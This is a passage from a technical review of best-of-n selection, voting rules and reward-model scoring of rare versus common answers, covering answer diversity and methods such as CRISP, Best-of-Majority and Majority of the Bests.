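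This is strong evidence that the reward models don't mainly follow frequency, because a model that did would score the most common wrong answer highest among the wrong answers. But the reward models may not have favoured rare wrong answers either, since most wrong samples may have been rare to begin with. To check this, we would need to know how often a wrong sample picked at random has a count below 5. Li and colleagues do not report this baseline, and there are three reasons to think it could be high.

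On easy questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer almost always appears fewer than five times in a batch. About a third of the MATH-500 questions were at level 1 for Qwen2.5-3B, meaning at least nine out of ten samples were correct. A batch of 32 samples on such a question usually contains about three wrong ones or fewer, which is too few for any wrong answer to appear five times.

Harder questions can also have many rare wrong answers. In the log from the small Llama model, Bay and Yearick found a median effective number of answers of about 13, so two random samples on a question with that median value agree about one time in 13. In a batch of 32, a random sample's answer would then appear about 3.4 times on average, including the sample itself. In a batch of 128, it would appear about 11 times on average, although a few very common answers can account for much of that. These figures are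 only a rough guide because they come from a different model and include correct answers.

Samples with the same answer may also have similar scores. Suppose a batch of 128 has 64 correct samples, 24 that share one wrong answer, and 40 split evenly among 20 other wrong answers. If the wrong samples' scores are independent and follow the same distribution, the highest-scoring wrong sample will have one of the 20 rare answers 62.5% of the time. If all samples with the same answer get the same score, the wrong answers have only 21 separate scores, and a rare answer will rank first among them about 95% of the time. Real scores probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

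The same observation can therefore support opposite conclusions. A rare answer might score highest among the wrong ones on 80% of questions. If random choice would give 60%, the reward model is favouring rare wrong answers. If random choice would give 95%, it is penalising them, and they still come first so often because there are so many of them. Everything Li and colleagues observed is compatible with a mild typicality bias.

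Their finding is still useful for selection, whatever the baseline. Under best-of-n, the wrong answer most likely to beat a correct one usually has only a few votes. Taking frequency into account, as their proposed CRISP method does, would remove many of these errors, but it would also remove correct answers with only a few votes.

### No direct test of rare correct answers

A brief search found no study that compares the scores of rare and common correct answers, though some of the experiments above come close to doing so.

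The benchmark by Frick and colleagues has 81,760 answers with correctness labels, but it leaves out most prompts where correct answers are rare. The researchers discarded prompts for which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct, except on benchmarks with very few valid options. With 32 answers per prompt, this rule removes every prompt with one, two or three correct answers. They reasoned, sensibly, that a lone correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a guess with nonsensical reasoning. A reward model can therefore do very well on this benchmark and still be poor at recognising rare correct answers.

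Shen and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They sorted the training examples for their scorer into four groups, according to whether an answer was correct and whether it was the most common in its batch. The group of correct answers that were not the most common is almost exactly what a direct test needs. Training raised the scorer's accuracy from 71.85% to 86.52% on one set of answers, but this figure combines all four groups. Much of the gain could come from rejecting popular wrong answers more often, since the scorer's rate of accepting wrong answers fell from 52.11% to 18.35%.

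A direct test could use the same four groups. For each question, a researcher would measure how often a correct sample scores higher than a wrong one, then compare questions where the correct answer is common with questions where it is rare. Rare correct answers occur mostly on hard questions, where a reward model may be less accurate for other reasons, so the two sets of questions would need similar difficulty by some measure that doesn't depend on the generator. Alternatively, the researcher could take samples from two generators that differ in how often they solve the same question, and check whether a correct solution scores lower when it comes from the generator that rarely finds it. Differences in the generators' writing styles could still affect the scores. Brown and colleagues have published up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of several sizes, which would provide much of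 the material for such a test.

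## Diversity and quality of selected outputs in open-ended tasks

Stories, advice and research ideas have no answer key, and majority voting usually makes no sense for them. Best-of-n still works, but people who ask for the same thing may keep getting the same idea. Chat models already repeat ideas before any selection. Best-of-n can narrow their output further, and will do so as n grows if the reward model always ranks the ideas in the same order. The two measurements of best-of-n described below compare answers to different prompts, so they would hardly show this loss of diversity.

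### Measuring diversity

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is the variety among repeated answers to one prompt, averaged over many prompts. Across-input diversity is the variety among answers to different prompts, with one answer taken from each. Suppose a model always writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper when asked for a story about the sea, and the same story about a taxi driver when asked for one about a city. The two stories differ completely, so across-input diversity is high, but per-input diversity is zero.

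The simplest measure is a count of distinct answers. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a hundred requests to Qwen3-8B to name a shade of blue produced 18 different shades. But a count treats a shade that appears once the same as one that appears eighty times. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, use the exponential of the entropy instead, which gives an effective number of answers:

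effective number = exp(−sum of p · log p over all valid answers)

If a model has three story premises with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the effective number of premises is 2.45. With equal probabilities it would be 3. (Bay and Yearick's formula for the same idea gives 2.17 for the unequal case.) Banayeeanzade and colleagues then divide the effective number by the number of valid answers, so that diversity runs from 0 to 1. They report validity, the probability that an answer is acceptable, separately, because otherwise a model could look diverse by producing nonsense.

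Long texts almost never match exactly, so researchers often convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs, so three stories with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2. Other measures count distinct phrases, and their results can differ. Two stories about the same lighthouse keeper in completely different words can have similar embeddings but score as diverse on a phrase count.

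### How narrow the pool already is

Best-of-n can only return an output the generator has produced. If a hundred samples contain 18 shades of blue, best-of-100 selects from those 18, even if the reward model would score another shade higher.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

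These similarities are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Any two descriptions of an iPhone case, for example, will have a lot in common. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter baseline. They also dispute the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which metaphors about time fall into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Their own clustering and labels did not show two groups. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real, but found that changes to the prompt reliably raise measured diversity.

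Repetition in responses to simple requests is clearer evidence of narrow pools because it can be measured without embeddings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city, and that 59% of the stories in a dataset written by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time".

They also explain why a higher temperature is a poor remedy. At one step of a story, they tried each candidate for the next token, let the model finish the text, and had another model judge whether the result was acceptable. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so any cut-off either dropped good tokens or let in bad ones. The losses multiply over a text, so a rule that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each step keeps only 12% of them after twenty steps.

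Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, can reduce the diversity of candidate answers, though how much depends on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models at several stages by counting distinct phrases, adjusted for length, across answers to the same prompt.

| Task | Base model | Final instruction model | Final reasoning model |
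|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The instruction model's outputs were about a third less varied on news summaries and 12% less varied on stories, but slightly more varied on general instructions. These figures are based on counting phrases, so they can't show whether the stories' plots also became less varied.

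### What selection does to the pool

The effect of best-of-n on variety depends on how the reward model ranks ideas. For the earlier example of three premises with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the table shows the effective number of premises among the winners over many runs of best-of-n on the same prompt.

| Samples | Most common premise always ranks first | Rarest premise always ranks first | Scores ignore the premise |
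|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 2.79 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 2.13 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.45 |

As in the earlier example of typicality bias, a reward model that scores the common premise higher removes nearly all the variety by eight samples. If it scores the rare premise higher, best-of-n at first makes the winners more varied, because it offsets the generator's tendency to produce the common one, but by a hundred samples the winners are all alike. Any fixed ranking has this result, including a correct one. If the rare premise is the best, returning it every time serves each reader well but leaves no variety between readers. A fall in diversity is therefore not evidence that a reward model has a typicality bias.

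Real scores also depend on how well each sample is written. A good version of the second-ranked premise can beat a weak version of the first, so the range of premises narrows more slowly. If the premise has no effect on the score, selection improves the writing and leaves the mix of premises unchanged.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The standard early comparison of best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning is the 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on examples to summarise Reddit posts. They then used a single reward model both to pick the best of 16 summaries and to train the LLaMA model further by reinforcement learning.

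Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the diversity of outputs for a single prompt, as measured by both phrases and embeddings. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered both per-input diversity and quality, although the researchers had expected that it might preserve variety.

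Across prompts, the summaries selected by best-of-16 were at least as varied in phrases and embeddings as the starting model's, while reinforcement learning reduced diversity slightly. Both methods used the same reward model, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the reduction. GPT-4 also judged the best-of-16 summaries to be better than those from reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning did better on general instructions.

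This result favours best-of-n, but the main comparison of per-input diversity excludes best-of-n. A model that always gave the same summary for a given Reddit post could still score well on diversity across 500 different posts. Including best-of-16 would have taken a lot of compute, because selecting 16 outputs for one prompt requires 256 samples.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) also measures diversity, using the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) across all outputs in a dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B with hidden statistical watermarks in its text, best-of-2 raised the ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. Choosing between two samples is very light selection, and the ratio tends to rise when texts get shorter, so the small increase may not reflect more varied ideas.

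The paper defends this measure by arguing that the variety users experience is variety across a dataset. That is reasonable for one person who asks many different questions once each, but wrong for a thousand people who each ask for a wedding speech, or for a researcher who asks the same model for ideas every morning.

Neither study measures how the variety of winning answers to a single prompt changes as n grows. A researcher could measure this without running best-of-n repeatedly. With 256 scored answers to one prompt, the formula by Beirami and colleagues gives each answer's chance of winning for any n well below 256. The researcher could then group the answers by idea, calculate the effective number of ideas at n = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and report it alongside the average human rating of the winners.

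### The formatting experiment

Researchers have tracked how the formatting of the winning outputs changes as n grows. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*, trained four reward models on preference data with controlled amounts of bold text and lists. For the baseline model, they removed every training example that contained either format. For the other three, they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text for one model, a list for another, and either format for the last.

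The first test gave the reward models pairs of answers that differed only in format. The baseline model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time and the version with a list 51% of the time. These rates rose to 83% and 80% with the addition of bold-text data equal to 0.7% of the baseline set and list data equal to 1.4%.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct then answered prompts from two collections at temperature 1, and each reward model picked the best of n answers. As n increased, bold text and lists each became more common in the selected answers under all four reward models, including the baseline, whose training data contained neither format. Under the model trained to favour both formats, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

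The shift is modest. If every prompt had a 42.8% chance of a bold answer and the reward model always ranked bold answers first, best-of-2 would already raise the share to 67%. Other differences between the samples evidently mattered more here than in the matched pairs. All the samples for many prompts may also have had the same format, so selection could not change the share on those prompts.

The experiment shows that selection can push outputs towards a feature a reward model favours, but a larger share of one format does not always mean less variety. The chance that only one of two random winners uses bold text rose from 49.0% at the start to 49.9% at the end, because the share of winners with bold text moved closer to half. For lists, the same chance fell from 49.0% to 45.9%. These figures pool all the prompts, and variety on a single prompt could have changed more.

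The direction of the shift also depends on the reward model. Among the public models in the same study, FsfairX preferred the bold version in 95.5% of pairs but the emoji version in only 15%, whereas Skywork-Critic preferred the emoji version in 97%. Best-of-n would therefore tend to make emojis rarer with FsfairX and more common with Skywork-Critic. This direction need not depend on how common emojis are in the generator's answers.

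Selection can also leave some features of the answers nearly unchanged. In an experiment with dialogue prompts, Gui and colleagues found that answers chosen by best-of-8 beat the original model's answers in most comparisons but had almost the same average length. Several methods that train the model on preferences had similar win rates but changed the average length much more.

### How reward models score divisive answers

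People often disagree about which open-ended answer is better. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 answers to 50 prompts. They also had 25 people compare the two answers in each of 500 pairs. They correlated the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges, and with the perplexity of the answers under 56 language models.

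All three kinds of scorer agreed less with people on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people on average rate about equally. If so, these differences can decide which answer best-of-n returns, even if they have little to do with quality. This would reduce variety if the models consistently scored one style higher, whereas random errors would favour different answers on different runs.

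Some of the drop in agreement would occur even if the scorer were equally accurate on every answer. The researchers selected answers of similar quality by removing those with unusually high or low ratings, and narrowing the range of ratings lowers the correlation. If average ratings follow a normal distribution, the strictest filter would by itself lower a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.37. Only a larger drop would suggest that reward models are worse at judging answers of similar quality.

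Disputed answers raise the same problem, since an answer whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 has an average near 3. The samples are also small. The most disputed 2% of the 750 answers is only 15, and a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of that size has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.70. The larger groups, which include up to 16% of the answers, are more reliable. Jiang and colleagues got consistent results when they chose the groups in other ways, but some of those methods may also restrict the range of ratings.

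A reward model that predicted average ratings more accurately would still not help divisive answers much. Suppose 40% of people give one story a 5 and the rest give it a 2, while everyone gives another story a 4. The averages are 3.2 and 4, so a reward model that predicted them perfectly would always score the second story higher. If both stories were in the batch, best-of-n would never return the first, although 40% of people prefer it. Training on pairwise comparisons leads to the same choice, because 60% of raters would pick the second story.

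A divisive answer is not necessarily original. People may disagree about a familiar joke because some find it rude, and they may all like a new one. The ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* are for overall quality, so they can't show whether reward models undervalue originality. To test that, researchers would need people to rate originality and quality separately, and would then compare the reward scores of original and conventional answers that people rated equally good. Nik Khah and Bahreini came close in subject by using stories, but they measured how predictable the text was rather than how original readers found it.

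### Quality alongside diversity

A measure of quality for single answers can improve while the set of answers gets worse. The win rate of best-of-n is an extreme case. Gui and colleagues show that it is n/(n + 1) when ties in score are negligible, so for n = 16 it is 94% whether the selected answers to a prompt are all different or nearly identical.

Reinforcement learning can raise the quality of individual answers while reducing their diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on NoveltyBench, which collects ten answers to each open-ended prompt. The best GRPO setting tested raised the average score of the first answer from 7.58 to 9.07, but it reduced the number of distinct answers among the ten from 4.33 to 3.19 and a combined measure of the set's usefulness from 4.01 to 3.83. These results show that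 the trade-off exists, but because they concern training, they don't show how large it is for best-of-n.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *diversity coverage*, which combines diversity and quality in one score. It is the sum of the quality scores of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total a set of that size could reach. Suppose four answers have scores of 8, 8, 6 and 5 out of 10, and the first two are the same idea. Coverage is (8 + 6 + 5) / 40, or 47.5%. Four copies of one answer with a score of 9 have a higher average quality but a coverage of only 22.5%.

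Eighteen open models listed 50 answers to each prompt. The table compares the single model with the best overall coverage on the training prompts to a model picked at random for each prompt.

| Prompts | Model used | Distinct answers | Average quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | Best overall | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| From real users | Random | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Curated | Best overall | 35.4 | 6.0 | 38.6% |
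| Curated | Random | 27.8 | 7.2 | 37.5% |

The more varied answers were worse on average on both sets of prompts. The extra variety clearly raised coverage on the real users' prompts, but on the curated prompts the lower quality cancelled out nearly all of the gain.

The distinct-answer counts are approximate because they rely on a classifier that agreed with human labels 79% of the time on its own test set. The quality scores are a bigger problem. They come from a reward model, and if it scores unusual answers too low, the varied sets will look worse than they are. Grading with a reward model would be an even bigger problem in a test of best-of-n, because selecting with one reward model and grading with a similar one raises measured quality even when readers would notice no improvement.

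## Trials of methods that favour frequent or familiar answers

Reward models sometimes score a rare wrong answer too highly, so several research groups have built selection rules that favour frequent or familiar answers. In most published tests, these rules beat plain best-of-n, often by several percentage points. They also throw away rare correct answers, but the tests seldom measure that loss separately.

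### One batch under three rules

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and a reward model scores each sample between 0 and 1.

| Final answer | Samples | Scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 0.65, 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Plain best-of-8 returns C, which has the highest single score. Reward-weighted voting adds the scores of samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total, which is A. Best-of-Majority drops every answer below a minimum share of the samples, then picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. With a minimum of 25%, it drops C and returns B.

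| If the correct answer is | Best-of-8 | Weighted voting | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the rare one | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A, the common one | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

If C is correct, like 22 on the clock puzzle, only best-of-8 selects it. Weighted voting would reject C even with a perfect score of 1, because A's total is 2.0. If C is wrong, best-of-8 still selects it because of its mistaken score. The other two rules reject it, although only one of them can be right. The counts and scores are the same in all three cases, so no rule that uses only these numbers can get all three right. The best rule depends on how often a rare answer with a top score is correct.

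### Weighted voting and CRISP

Unlike best-of-n, weighted voting depends on the scale of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would give each sample nearly equal weight, which would make weighted voting almost the same as plain voting. Developers therefore usually rescale the scores first.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that weighted voting can fail even when the scores are exact. In a simple case of the kind the paper constructs, the best answer has quality 1 and probability 10%, while a mediocre answer has quality 0.5 and probability 40%. The mediocre answer's expected total score is twice as large, so it wins almost every time once there are enough samples. This failure requires partly good answers. If every answer is either right or wrong and the scores are exactly 1 or 0, the wrong answers total zero, so a single correct sample is enough to win.

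CRISP, the method of Li and colleagues, builds on weighted voting. It is their remedy for reward models that overrate rare wrong answers, and it works in rounds:

1. The generator writes 16 solutions, and the program groups them by final answer.
2. If all the solutions agree, the program stops and returns their answer.
3. Otherwise it rescales the reward scores and adds them up within each group.
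4. It takes the best solution from the leading group, or from each of the two leading groups, and keeps only its opening steps.
5. The generator writes new solutions that continue from those openings, and the program regroups and rescores everything.

After at most three rounds, the program returns the answer whose group has the highest total. The table gives accuracy in percent for the same two generators and two reward models as in the earlier comparison of voting with best-of-n. Voting, best-of-n and weighted voting used 32 samples.

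| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Llama3.1-8B: GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83 | 64 | 31 | 91 | 57 | 16 |
| Best-of-32, process model | 87 | 61 | 34 | 95 | 62 | 23 |
| Weighted voting, whole-solution model | 83 | 67 | 31 | 89 | 53 | 20 |
| Weighted voting, process model | 86 | 60 | 36 | 94 | 62 | 24 |
| Tree search, whole-solution model | 92 | 67 | 34 | 90 | 43 | 13 |
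| Tree search, process model | 95 | 71 | 31 | 95 | 57 | 19 |
| Beam search | 95 | 73 | 34 | 94 | 56 | 15 |
| CRISP, whole-solution model | 91 | 70 | 36 | 89 | 49 | 18 |
| CRISP, process model | 96 | 76 | 39 | 95 | 67 | 26 |

With the process model, CRISP matched or beat every other method in all six settings. Its results with the whole-solution model were mixed. On MATH-500 with Llama3.1-8B, it scored 49%, behind weighted voting at 53% and plain voting at 57%. Weighted voting by itself was not clearly better than best-of-n, since their scores with the process model never differed by more than 2 points.

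Single runs are noisy. Over five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the process model, best-of-n averaged 65.2%, weighted voting 68.6% and CRISP 76.8%. On average, CRISP led weighted voting by about 8 points, half the lead shown in the table.

Most of CRISP's gain does not seem to come from adding up scores by answer. Li and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Whole-solution model | Process model |
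|---|---|---|
| Full CRISP | 73% | 78% |
| Without early stopping | 72% | 76% |
| Without grouping by answer | 71% | 75% |
| Without continuing from earlier openings | 64% | 72% |

Grouping by answer added 2 or 3 points, and reusing promising openings added 9 or 6. CRISP's results are therefore weak evidence that counting frequency helps much by itself. Reusing openings can also work against a rare answer. If the correct solution starts with an unusual step and its group is not among the leading groups, later rounds will not build on that step.

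Li and colleagues justify the grouping by noting that a group's total is its number of samples times its average score, so a correct answer beats a wrong one with a higher average if it is sufficiently more common. Eight correct samples averaging 0.4 total 3.2, while two wrong ones averaging 0.9 total 1.8. The researchers accept that the method works better when the generator often gives the correct answer. By the same calculation, a correct answer with two samples averaging 0.9 loses to a wrong one with eight averaging 0.4.

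### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority uses frequency only to decide which answers are eligible for selection. Di and colleagues designed it for tasks that allow k attempts and count as successful if at least one of the k returned answers is good. When k = 1, it returns a single answer, like an ordinary selection rule.

Their main theorem limits the regret, which is the quality of the best possible answer minus that of the best answer returned. Quality runs from 0 to 1. The limit has two parts. One is the reward model's error on the best answer itself, which no selection rule can repair. The other depends on the reward model's average squared error ε² over the generator's samples and on the probability p of the best answer. With enough samples, it is roughly

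2 × √(ε² / (p × k))

so it shrinks when the reward model is more accurate or the rule may return more answers, and it grows when the best answer is rarer. If ε² is 0.001 and k is 1, this part is 0.2 for an answer with a probability of 10%, but 0.63 for one with a probability of 1%. For a probability of 0.1% it is 2, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a reward model with a small average error cannot be badly wrong about a common answer, because a large error there would raise the average. An answer that passes the filter is almost certainly common enough for this argument to apply. Plain best-of-n has no such filter, so its worst-case loss grows with the number of samples. Di and colleagues also prove that no other rule can improve on their limit by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so the difficulty with very rare answers is not specific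 to Best-of-Majority.

The minimum share is hard to choose in practice. The theorem sets it at three-quarters of p, so the user has to know how rare the best answer is before finding it. A minimum of 7.5% suits an answer with a probability of 10%, but it will almost always drop one with a probability of 1%. The theorem also requires many samples, about 1,500 for the 10% answer and 18,000 for the 1% answer.

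Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority on GSM8K, MATH-500 and problems from AIME 2024, with two small Qwen models as generators and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. They drew 500 samples per problem, or 2,000 for one generator on GSM8K, and returned k answers, with k between 1 and 10. With the stronger generator, Qwen3-4B, Best-of-Majority beat both voting and best-of-n on MATH-500 for every k. On the other two benchmarks, it beat best-of-n only when k was small. With the weaker generator, it matched best-of-n on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

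They also varied the number of samples on AIME 2024 from 100 to 2,000. As the number grew, best-of-n tended to get worse, voting stayed low, and Best-of-Majority held roughly steady. The filter was mild. With 100 samples the minimum share was 1.5%, which removes only answers that appear once. From 200 samples upwards it was 0.5%, which is ten copies out of 2,000. An answer that the generator gives 2% of the time would usually survive. The experiment therefore supports dropping extremely rare answers, but not using a strict filter like the 25% in the example with eight samples.

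The defence of the filter rests on pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst where an estimate is uncertain, which reinforcement learning researchers use when they cannot collect new data. Di and colleagues argue that an answer with a low probability under the generator seldom appears in the reward model's training data, so its score deserves little trust. However, an answer that the generator rarely produces can still be common in that data. AceMath-7B-RM, for example, was trained on solutions by several different language models. A solution that Qwen3-4B almost never writes may be routine for one of those models, and the reward model may score it accurately.

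### Majority of the Bests

In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) combine best-of-n selection with majority voting. They draw N samples and score each one once. They then pick m of these at random, with replacement, record the answer with the highest score, and repeat this about 10,000 times. The final answer is the one recorded most often. The repeated selection takes little computing time because it generates no new samples.

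The subset size m moves the rule between voting and best-of-n, as the batch of eight from the start of the section shows.

| Subset size | A wins | B wins | C wins | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | A |
| 2 | 39.1% | 37.5% | 23.4% | A |
| 3 | 24.4% | 42.6% | 33.0% | B |
| 5 | 9.5% | 41.8% | 48.7% | C |

With subsets of one sample, the rule is plain voting. If the subsets are as large as the batch, the top-scored sample appears in at least 63% of them and wins every time it appears, so the rule becomes plain best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues either set the subset size m to the square root of N or had the program try a series of sizes and keep the one at which the winners' shares changed least from one size to the next. The two versions had similar accuracy.

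They reason that best-of-n is partly a matter of luck. Best-of-64 had a success rate between 10% and 90% on about 175 of 500 mathematics questions. If the correct answer wins more often than any other on such a question, returning the most frequent winner makes a likely success nearly certain.

The tests covered all 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models. Majority of the Bests improved on best-of-n in 25 of them. The table shows accuracy with 128 samples from Qwen2.5-3B, scored by the reward model GRM. MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests.

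| Benchmark | Best-of-128 | Voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

On MATH-500, the gain over best-of-n ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points across all six pairs of generator and reward model, and the gain over weighted voting ranged from 0 to 2.5 points. Weighted voting performed very poorly on CommonsenseQA. The scale of the scores may be the cause, because when scores are negative, each extra copy of an answer lowers its total.

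The rule puts rare answers at a disadvantage even when the reward model is right about them. With 128 samples and subsets of 11, a correct answer with a single copy and the highest score appears in only 8.3% of the subsets. The rule can select it only if the wins in the other subsets are spread over many answers. The answer would need eight copies that all outscore everything else to be sure of winning more than half the subsets.

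Rakhsha and colleagues sorted questions by how often the generator was right and how accurate the reward model was. Moving from the full batch to smaller subsets hurt performance most when the generator was weak and the reward model was accurate, the conditions that give rare correct answers their best chance under best-of-n. They also note that if the most frequent winner across the subsets is wrong, their method is almost certain to fail, while an ordinary best-of-m might still succeed by luck.

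### Penalties on unfamiliar text

A penalty on unfamiliar text could also be used on essays or stories because, unlike the rules above, it does not need final answers that repeat. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) creates such a penalty by reversing a bonus given to robots and game-playing programs that explore. Those systems earn the bonus for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest something new.

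The method starts from the reward model's internal activations partway through its layers. A second, smaller network learns to predict these activations from the prompt and answer. Its training examples are ordinary answers that the generator wrote to GSM8K training questions, without any labels for correctness. At selection time, a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike those examples, so the program lowers its score:

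cautious score = reward score − λ × (prediction error)²

In the experiments, λ sets the weight of the penalty, from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the main reward model was an older one from the OpenAssistant project. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
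|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

Caution reduced overoptimisation. On GSM8K, it scored 9.6 points higher than the reward model alone at 512 samples. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% gain, which is the relative improvement of caution's best result over the reward model's result at 512 samples. Caution's best result was 3.3 points higher than the reward model's best result.

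On the two harder benchmarks, using the penalty alone to choose the most ordinary-looking answer beat using the reward model, with or without the penalty. This shows how badly the reward model performed there. The penalty might not help as much with a good reward model.

The penalty may also reflect format more than reasoning. In one of the published examples, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first among 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. That answer lacked the marker that the prompt required before the final number, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why its penalty was high. The best MATH-500 score was 13.6%, but a smaller model from the same family was right about 27% of the time with a single sample in the log that Bay and Yearick analysed. Many correct answers may have been counted as wrong because of their format, in which case part of caution's gain comes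 from choosing properly formatted answers.

The penalty worked less well when the small network predicted the activations of a random network instead of the reward model's. Accuracy at 512 samples then never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same weight. A larger prediction network fitted its training examples better but made selection worse, apparently because it also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

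Caution's penalty does not depend on how often an answer appears among the samples, so a rare correct answer is not always at a disadvantage. A solution that appears in one sample in a hundred could have a low penalty if its steps and prose are ordinary. An unusual proof would probably have a high penalty, even if the generator wrote it often.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a stricter form of pessimism, which limits how far selection can change the generator's behaviour. The rule multiplies each answer's original probability by

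(score − c) / β, or by zero if the score is below c

where β sets the strength of the limit and c is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The program achieves this by accepting or rejecting samples at random. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as probable as before, however many samples the program draws.

Suppose β is 0.1, and one answer with a probability of 1% scores 1 while all others score 0. The rule returns that answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. This protects well against a mistaken score, but the rule usually misses the best answer when the score is right. Yu and colleagues call the approach overly conservative. They note that its accuracy does not fall as samples are added, but that it has difficulty beating best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples.

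### Consensus rules for safety

Some safety methods suppress unusual outputs on purpose. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a hidden flaw in a program. Their method combines several models and returns an output only when enough of them give it a reasonable probability. Otherwise it declines to answer. The aim is to keep the risk close to the average risk of the safest few models, even if the user does not know which models those are.

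In a simplified version with three models, an output's chance of selection is the average of the two lowest probabilities the models give it. If one compromised model gives a harmful output 5% of the time and the others never do, that average is zero and the system never returns the output. It also never returns a brilliant answer that only one model can find. But an answer that all three models give 5% of the time keeps its 5% chance, because the rule removes answers for not being shared rather than for being rare.

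Losing a good answer is easier to accept here, because the system can decline and the user can look elsewhere, while one harmful output may do lasting damage. The protection fails if the models share the same fault. Yu and colleagues expect caution to work on safety tasks too, but they tested it only on reasoning problems.

### Can these benchmarks show the cost?

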